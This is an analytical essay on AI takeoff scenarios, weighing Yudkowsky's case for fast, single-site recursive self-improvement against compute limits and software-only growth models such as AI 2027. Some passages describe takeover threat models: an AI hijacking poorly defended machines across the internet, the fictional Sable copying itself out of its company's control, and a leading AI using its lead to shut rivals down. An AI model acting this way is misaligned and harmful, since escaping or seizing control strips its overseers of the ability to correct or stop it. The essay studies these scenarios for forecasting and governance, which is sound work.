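# Yudkowsky's fast takeoff scenario: self-improving AI in a single data centre, and what it means for governance

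## What a takeoff is, and why speed and place are separate questions

An AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has argued since 2008 that one AI system inside a single project could make this transition in weeks or less by improving itself. Other researchers expect it to take much longer, with several companies at roughly the same level and the work spread over many data centres.

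*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an official synthesis written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it slows down, keeps its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically because AI begins to speed up AI research. In the last case, a government would want to know how long it had to react and whom it was dealing with.

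### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the argument in *Technological Singularity*. He thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, and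 that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

All this takes up very little of a long paper, which is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain, and it leaves a good deal open. Even if every machine can design a better one, the steps need not be large or quick. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement, even if the series went on forever. To expect an explosion, one needs some reason to think that the steps don't shrink and don't take longer and longer.

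Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, which was wrong. He was closer about its form, predicting a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which people would teach partly by positive and negative reinforcement. In a science fiction story, a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". That improvement is gradual and comes from hardware, so the claim that a takeoff could happen within weeks inside one building needs further argument.

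Yudkowsky popularised the usual name for the process, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reasonably asks what the "self" is. Good took it to be a machine. Today it might be one trained model, or a company with its staff, chips and many thousands of running copies, or arguably the whole industry. Choosing between these requires knowing roughly how a developer makes a model.

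### How developers make and run a model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is physically a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discusses training because he thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

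Both stages use *compute*, the computing power used for training, testing or running AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, usually Nvidia's H100. An *H100-equivalent* is any hardware with the computing capacity of one H100. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

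That long final run is the famous part of the process, but it takes only a minority of the research money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final training runs. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending. The compute that researchers, human or AI, need to test their ideas is called *experiment compute*, and much of the later disagreement is about it.

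Once training is over, the developer can load the file onto many chips and run many copies at once. Most people encounter AI at this stage, as customers. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers and most went to research and development.

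Some of the copies work for the developer instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Experiments, training runs and running copies can all use the same chips. Until a company gets more hardware, running a million more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

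The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is 15 to 37 times the estimated capacity of the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, its biggest training run of 2024. But a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Over a few weeks, a developer can therefore use only chips that already exist.

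### Getting more out of the same chips

A developer with a fixed set of chips can still get a better model by using them better. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. The name is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a company runs 50,000 H100s for 100 days. One H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and real training runs get only part of that, say 30%. The run then performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Now suppose the company's researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a third of the compute. If the company repeats the run with these methods, on the same chips for another 100 days, it still performs 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its effective compute is 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>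 and the model is better. If it also doubled its chips, its effective compute would be six times that of the first run.

Both factors have grown fast. According to Epoch AI's trend page, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is much harder to measure because developers publish so little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical study that places many models and tests on one scale, gives a main estimate of about a sixfold gain a year. A later Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, though the writer admits that his guess could easily change.

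A single multiplier also hides the fact that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. The same essay gives the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which in one set of experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. When gains depend on scale in this way, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in hardware, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would see less of it.

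### Three loops, and the one that fits inside a building

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. AI could improve its software, which covers training methods, data and everything else that isn't hardware. It could also design better chips, or use robots to build and run the factories that make them. Forethought gives rough figures for each loop.

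| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model; much less for smaller changes | About 50% | About 10<sup>12</sup> times |
| Better chip designs | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 10<sup>6</sup> times |
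| More chips | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10<sup>5</sup> times, using energy captured on Earth |

The probabilities are judgements that set aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. The delays are better supported and matter more here. However good the designer is, a new chip design has to leave the data centre to be manufactured, and the hardware comes back months later. The factories and their machines belong to a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Building more factories takes even longer and needs mines, power and construction crews.

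A better training method, by contrast, can run straight away on the chips that produced it, and so can the improved model that follows. This is why the scenario of a takeoff inside one existing data centre depends on the software loop. If that loop were strong enough to keep accelerating with no new chips, the result would be a *software-only intelligence explosion*. Forethought's even odds on the loop's strength are far from proof that this would happen, and "The case for a takeoff driven by software alone" covers the growth equations behind them. The argument also establishes little about place, because a software loop that could run in one building could equally well run across twenty.

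### Speed, lead and location

Yudkowsky calls the event he expects *foom*, a term that combines a claim about how long it takes with a claim about who is ahead. Many readers also imagine it happening on one machine in one room. These three ideas are separate, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

A *fast takeoff* lasts weeks or less. Its length depends partly on how much each round of self-improvement gains and partly on the *generation time*, which is how long one full round takes, from an idea to a better AI at work. If a new model needs three months of training, a six-week takeoff would be over before one new training run had finished. A takeoff of weeks would therefore require much shorter training or very large gains from adjusting existing models. Forethought thinks a developer could make and test some of these adjustments in a day. The speed may also change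 during a takeoff. In one course that Forethought finds plausible, software progress is rapid until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then slows, and is followed by an industrial expansion that starts slowly and eventually becomes very fast.

A *local takeoff* is one in which a single project leaves all others far behind. A fast takeoff is more likely to be local. If the runner-up is six months behind and the leader's takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If the takeoff lasts five years, the same six months might matter very little. But a fast takeoff need not be local, because rivals could be only days behind when it begins, or they could copy the leader's methods. Some copying has already happened. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. In theory,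 a follower who knows what works can skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's comparatively high share of spending on final training runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's low share is not, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. A slow takeoff could also be local if one company held most of the chips and kept its methods secret for years.

A *single-site takeoff* runs inside one data centre. Whether a takeoff happens at one site is a separate question from whether one project leads it. The owner of a data centre and the developer using it can be different companies. SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its data centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A company that spread its research over twenty sites on three continents could have a fast, local takeoff that was not single-site. Two rivals renting neighbouring halls of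 one complex could reach superintelligence in the same month, in which case the takeoff would happen at one site without either rival leading.

The single-site version of Yudkowsky's scenario is at one end of this range. In it, one AI system improves its own software on chips its developer already has, and goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or less, inside one data centre, while every other project is still far behind. At the other end, several developers improve their systems over years, on hardware at many sites. Each round of improvement has to wait for experiments, training runs and data, so no project gets far ahead for long. Quite a few of the positions people hold are somewhere between these two.

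## Yudkowsky's case for a takeoff in weeks at one site

Yudkowsky (2008) set out his claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson that December. He thought it likely that AI would at some point make a fast, local jump in ability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. This would probably include molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), which the AI might develop by ordering custom proteins from laboratories over the internet.

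Yudkowsky did not calculate the timescale. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he wrote that jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls would make the course of a takeoff impossible to predict with numbers. In *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), he accepted that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a range of a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. The argument therefore depends on the leading AI finishing before anyone else can catch up with it or stop it, rather than on a fixed number of weeks.

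### Reinvesting intelligence

People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but nobody has used science to redesign the brain that does the science. An AI could do something like this. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. A human programmer could do the same job, but an AI that runs on the old algorithm can install the new one and start its next job with a better memory. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the term for this idea, "recursive self-improvement", to a text Yudkowsky wrote in 2001.

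In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the strength of this effect as a question of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking power an AI gains by using the thinking power it has to get better algorithms, faster processing or more hardware. He had earlier compared this with interest on a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially, *y* = e<sup>*mt*</sup>.

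Growth could also be faster than exponential. Suppose human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now suppose the researchers run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine, the third takes four and a half, and after 36 months the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky calls this argument naive, since physics limits how fast computers can get. He concludes only that a trend driven by researchers should bend upwards once the researchers speed up.

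Yudkowsky doesn't expect new chips to matter much, because they require factories, and slow investments do worse than quick ones when the gains can be reinvested immediately. He compares a 100-fold return in one year with a 1.001-fold return in one hour. An AI that reinvested the second every hour would multiply its initial investment about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code first and build chip factories much later, if at all.

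### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics, *k*, to describe the possible outcomes. In a uranium pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if *k* is above one. Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, with *k* at 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

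The level took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without them *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the delayed neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

For an AI, *k* stands loosely for how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky sketches a world for each range:

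- With *k* below one, self-improvement fizzles out. Even millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone.
- With *k* slightly above one, AI speeds up the whole world economy together. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
- With *k* well above one and quick reinvestment, a single AI runs away from everyone else.

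Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from the uranium analogy, and he would be wrong to, since it provides no estimate of *k* for an AI. But it helps explain why generation time matters so much. An AI that becomes 10% better at AI research in each round needs 49 rounds to become a hundred times better. If a round takes a day, this takes seven weeks. If each round requires a new three-month training run, it takes about twelve years. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI editing its own source code in memory, where a round might be very short. Developers now get much of their improvement by training new models, which is closer to the slower case.

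Yudkowsky thinks most self-improving programs get stuck rather than take off. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he gives the example of a self-optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and can be applied to itself, but whose gains soon hit a limit. He claims that AIs will either get stuck like this or break through, with very little in between. Progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which *Hard Takeoff* argues is unlikely. By his count, a processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> consecutive operations in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, which is a narrow range among all the speeds a process might have.

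This is probably the weakest part of the case. One reader objected under the post that human researchers build the AI, test it and pay for its hardware, so the process begins on a human timescale. The speed of its progress is therefore not a random draw from every possible speed. Another reader pointed out that *m* in the growth equation can take any value, with no gap between the slow values and the fast ones. An accelerating process would eventually become faster than a human timescale, but that could take years.

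### What human evolution adds

Yudkowsky's main evidence that *k* is above one is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection is a very poor designer. It has no foresight, and a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of half a million. When such a mutation does spread, it takes about 875 generations. Yudkowsky assumes that the power of selection stayed roughly constant over the relevant period.

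Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that better brains did not become steeply harder to design. If they had, the later steps in human ancestry should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. On the dates he uses, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. He also argues that intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

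He also argues from the growth of the brain during human evolution. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so more efficient ways of thinking could have led to a smaller brain with the same abilities. Instead the brain grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Software and hardware could reinforce each other in the same way in an AI. And if evolution made steady gains as a blind search of constant power, a designer that becomes smarter with every gain should progress at an accelerating rate.

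Yudkowsky discusses two serious objections. The first is that much of the human advantage may come from speech and writing, which let knowledge build up across many people and centuries, and a species can gain that ability only once. He accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed all of them. For instance, people still cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another or add brain tissue at will. The second objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, which would hide the growing difficulty of improving it. He answers that each useful mutation must still have brought a sizeable benefit, or it would hardly ever have spread.

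Both answers are reasonable, but the evidence ends at the human level. Beyond it, Yudkowsky relies on the lack of any known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just where humans happen to be, and on signs that our minds are far from optimal. Most people, for example, can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Chess gives some idea of how much can be gained from better algorithms. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power.

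All this makes it plausible that much better minds are possible and that there is no limit just above human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could find the improvements. Evolution tested its designs on living animals over millions of years. A designer with insight would need far fewer tests, but a takeoff of weeks depends on how many fewer, and we can't determine that from fossils.

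### Spare hardware and the small project

An AI could also speed up by acquiring more computers. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need another fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds weaknesses and takes over poorly defended machines across the internet, though it might also simply rent computers. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times faster. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and each later improvement would have more hardware to work on. Similarly, adding enough bricks to the uranium pile can make it go critical even though each brick is the same as before.

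People later nicknamed this picture "a brain in a box in a basement". It involved a thousand processors and, according to *What I Think If Not Why*, a small pool of programmers to teach the AI at first. By 2013 the project might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. Yudkowsky thought that even a moderately well-funded project might match the research effort of all humanity, because that effort is smaller than it looks. Few people are scientists, and they duplicate one another's work and communicate slowly, by talking and writing. Their neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second.

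He also thought adding people was a poor way to get more intelligence. Ten programmers with one year of experience each can't replace one programmer with ten years of experience, and no number of chimpanzees can replace a person. He expected faster or larger minds to add more intelligence than extra minds would, and better-designed minds to add the most.

The original scenario was therefore local in that one project had the AI, but not confined to one site, since the AI soon spread to machines all over the world.

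This step now looks less plausible, at least at the size he imagined. He contrasted the slow growth of the human brain with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. An AI already running on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need 500 million of them to do that, which is more than 300 times the capacity of Colossus 2. A developer could still give the AI a useful but far smaller boost by reassigning chips that serve customers. Anthropic, for example, already devotes most of its compute spending to research and development, so reassigning everything its customers use would less than double its research compute.

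### Why one project would keep the gains

Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast but doubted that one project would capture it. Yudkowsky replied in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008) that AI programs differed too much to share improvements. A chess program's developers could download a database of games, but no one sold ready-made understanding to plug into any AI. Even two copies of one program that learned about apples separately would store the idea in different forms. An AI could easily use a change to its own code but would struggle to sell it to an AI with a different design. AIs clever enough to translate such improvements for one another would already be clever enough to do AI theory, and by then the takeoff should have begun.

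The 2013 paper adds that a leading AI project might keep its progress secret, just as Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, did not immediately tell the world about it. The paper also describes how a short lead could grow. If the runner-up is seven days behind when the leader's AI reaches superintelligence, the leader might use those seven days to gain enough technology to shut its rivals down or restrict them. Knowledge crosses borders, so countries rarely pull away from each other like this. China, for example, can grow faster than Australia by importing what others have already worked out. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because chimpanzees had no access to the new genes.

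Yudkowsky's first reason is much weaker now. The leading language models all build on the transformer, so an improvement that one developer finds has a good chance of helping another. MiniMax also copied from Claude without access to its rival's code. Yudkowsky had already softened his view slightly in 2013. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their improvements, and he wrote that this made him think Hanson's picture of many AIs growing together was "not completely unthinkable". Secrecy still works to some extent, but it usually only delays rivals.

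Yudkowsky's better reason for predicting a single winner was that he expected enormous returns on reinvestment. He said this counted for more with him than the differences between programs. In an example he finds too extreme to believe, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence five seconds later. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, however similar the programs are.

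So Yudkowsky's case depends most on the claim that an AI about as good as people at AI research could quickly find very large improvements on the hardware it has. If this is true, a lead of days could be decisive. If it is false, extra hardware gives the leader a single jump and secrecy gives it a lead of perhaps some months, and neither leads to superintelligence in weeks. Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano direct their objections largely at this claim, as covered in "The case for a gradual takeoff across many projects". In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, Hanson (2010) compares minds to cities, which people improve by getting many details right, without any grand theory of cities.

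### From the basement to the data centre

In 2008 Yudkowsky also wrote down which outcomes would count against his view. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would build a mind that did many tasks well but could not really modify itself, and that researchers would then raise it fairly smoothly to average human ability, perhaps with huge amounts of hardware. This would count against his view "to some degree". He ruled out a stronger outcome, in which such a mind kept improving smoothly past the cleverest humans without ever gaining enough insight into its own workings to set off an intelligence explosion.

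For some years language models followed a course that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Human researchers improved them, spending heavily on chips, and the models contributed little to the work. AI has now begun to carry out some of the research at Anthropic, so his stronger prediction can be tested. Rapid acceleration as models take over more of the research would support it, while a long, smooth climb well beyond human ability would contradict it.

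Yudkowsky's earlier work touched on the large data centre. The 2013 paper says a takeoff might start when someone with money applies unprecedented computing power to algorithms that scale tolerably well. Yudkowsky also considers a large organisation whose AI needs huge amounts of hardware from the start. Such an AI would be hard to speed up with more machines, because it would already occupy so many. But an AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, which leaves more to gain by improving them. Yudkowsky said he was uncertain which effect would be larger.

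Deep learning turned this side case into the main one, because the best models came from enormous training runs on chips in large data centres. Yudkowsky conceded in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to get as far as GPT-4. In 2017, DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero to superhuman strength at Go without using human games. A fairly simple system had gained ability very fast without redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was.

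Self-improvement so has a smaller part in his later thinking. He now believes that ordinary improvements by human developers may cause very large leaps before any recursive self-improvement. He still thinks a takeoff follows once AI passes a certain level, which he puts well above that of John von Neumann, a mathematician whose quickness awed other famous scientists. Yudkowsky had used the same yardstick in 2013, when he imagined many fast copies of von Neumann's mind exploring computer science in more depth than anyone had before. He reasoned that if the copies couldn't build something better than themselves, people couldn't either. He took this as an upper limit on the level needed for a takeoff, and guessed that one would begin well below it, far short of the all-round superiority that Good had assumed. The reasoning holds for whether a better AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the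 copies would build one in weeks, since they might still have to wait for their experiments.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, tells a takeover story that fits the newer view. A fictional company runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. Sable becomes dangerous because a new method lets it think on a very large scale on hardware the company already owns, although nobody has set it to rewrite its own code. It then gets copies of itself out of the company's control, gathers resources elsewhere, and only later makes itself much smarter. The first jump in ability therefore happens in the data centre, but most of what follows happens outside it. The takeover also starts before the takeoff is complete, so an AI in this story could do great harm even if self-improvement turned out to be slow.

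### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, defended the basement scenario in 2025 with a different argument. He expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that researchers haven't discovered yet, one that learns more like a brain, rather than from language models. He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core, because eight billion people share essentially one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how.

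Byrnes's central guess is that once an AI of this kind does anything impressive that language models cannot, superintelligence will be between zero and 30 person-years of research away. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in the form of a story, puts a comparable gap at millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, a small team could do that research without any help from the AI, and rivals would have very little time to notice. The takeoff would then be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement.

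He thinks the gap is small because of how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful long before it understands much. An AI that has to work things out for itself would be unimpressive until nearly all its parts were in place. After that, he says, nothing would be left to slow it down, since researchers who got stuck could turn to 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He admits that very profitable technologies rarely lie undiscovered for years and then arrive suddenly, but it does happen, and one of his examples is wheels on suitcases.

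The upper end of his estimate, thirty person-years, would occupy a team of 60 for six months, and a larger team might not be much faster. A takeoff in weeks needs a figure nearer the bottom of his range.

Researchers who replied to Byrnes doubted that the first version would work so well. It might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain to match top experts, in which case it would appear first in the biggest data centres and improve from there. Its developers would also combine it with language models, which would make the transition more gradual. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Someone could explain much of how language models work in 30 pages, but making them as good as they are took many years of research.

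AlphaGo Zero gives some support to each side. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. But Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range, and an earlier version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games.

One argument against a sudden jump is that evolution builds by small, useful steps, so an incomplete version of the brain's method should also be useful, and people should see the complete one coming. One reply is that inventors also developed the steam engine gradually, through cruder machines that worked, yet someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in.

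Progress in language models is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because he expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI. That progress does make a late and sudden appearance easier to imagine, since the new AI would have to achieve more before it stood out. But by then every large developer would also have AI systems capable of research, and could set them to work on the new idea as soon as word got out.

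## The case for a takeoff driven by software alone

Most researchers who now expect a rapid takeoff start from AI systems like those that large developers already use internally. In their scenario, a developer has an AI that can do everything its human researchers do, and runs a great many copies of it on the chips it already has. The copies take over the work of improving AI software. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* places this process "inside a data centre". In its scenario, AI first becomes superintelligent at AI research, and only then designs an algorithm that can learn other jobs from little data.

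The software-only scenario relies on Yudkowsky's argument about reinvested intelligence but doesn't require a small team or a secret trick. In most versions, the takeoff lasts months rather than hours. Supporters have tried to calculate the timescale, which Yudkowsky said in 2008 he thought was impossible.

### AI 2027's account of automated research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this case. It is a story with two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the pace of that story. It assumes that in March 2027 a developer has a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the programming for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median estimate of the time from there to superintelligence, with no increase in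 training compute, is about a year.

For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need using the same chips without help from AI, and how many times faster the research would go with that help.

| Milestone | Speed-up of research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | March 2027 (assumed) |
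| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at 25 times the normal pace and four weeks at 250 times. In the simulation, the pace rises gradually from 25 to 250 times, and that research takes about four months.

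The first speed-up is surprisingly small. With 5% of its compute, the developer can run the superhuman coder as 30 agents for every human researcher, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose this would make coding about 100 times faster. But they estimate that research as a whole would go only five times faster, because people would still have to choose and interpret the experiments, and the experiments would still take time to run.

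The later speed-ups are harder to believe because they could require several advances at once, each remarkable on its own. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives one way to make research 2,500 times faster: AI would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment.

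Kokotajlo and Lifland were extremely uncertain. Their 80% interval for how long humans would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They therefore gave only about a one in ten chance that AI would go from superhuman coder to superintelligence in less than three months, and a smaller chance that it would do so in a matter of weeks.

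The expected starting date has moved back and forth. When the story came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all, mainly because of new measurements of how much AI already speeds up research (see "How much AI is speeding up AI research so far").

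These revisions are mostly about when the process starts. How long it lasts depends on whether AI's ability to find further improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to describe this contest. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The equation therefore raises labour to a power λ (lambda), usually less than one. In an illustration that the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson gives, three times as many researchers raise the pace of progress by half, which makes λ about 0.37. Improvements also get harder to find as efficiency rises, and a second number, β (beta), measures how quickly. Together these give

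d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *c* is a constant. With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. With AI researchers, *L* is compute multiplied by efficiency, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. If the number of chips is fixed, *L* is simply proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

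d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

with a new constant *k*. If λ equals β, efficiency grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond in Yudkowsky's example. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer and progress gradually slows down, although it never quite stops. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which has to be above one for growth to accelerate. Some of them use *r* for the whole exponent 1+λ−β instead, but below it always means λ/β.

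Suppose efficiency doubles ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. Each doubling takes 2<sup>−(λ−β)</sup> times as long as the one before. If λ−β is 0.1, that factor is 0.93, and the ten doublings together take about 7.5 times as long as the first. If λ−β is 0.5, the factor is 0.71, and they take about 3.3 times as long.

| λ − β | Ten doublings if the first takes three months | Ten doublings if the first takes one week |
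|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (slowing down) | 42 months | 14 weeks |
| 0 (exponential) | 30 months | 10 weeks |
| 0.1 (accelerating) | 22 months | 7.5 weeks |
| 0.5 (accelerating strongly) | 10 months | 3.3 weeks |

Over ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, the starting speed matters more than whether *r* is a little above or below one. Growth that accelerates can still take almost two years to achieve that gain, while growth that slows throughout can take 14 weeks if it starts fast enough. At the recent rate of about a sixfold gain a year, efficiency doubles in a little over four and a half months. For the first doubling to take three months, research must go about one and a half times faster than that, and for it to take a week, about 20 times faster. In AI 2027, a speed-up of about 20 times arrives only around the time of the superhuman AI researcher.

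Taken literally, the equation can give impossible results. With λ−β at 0.5 and a first doubling of three months, efficiency becomes infinite after a little over ten months. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, whereas a real developer first has to test it and often has to train a new model. Forethought points out that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. "Whether experiments, training time and data hold the process back" covers these delays.

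### Estimating *r*

Past data give a rough estimate of *r*. If efficiency and research labour have both grown at steady rates, the extra labour must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. *r* is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour.

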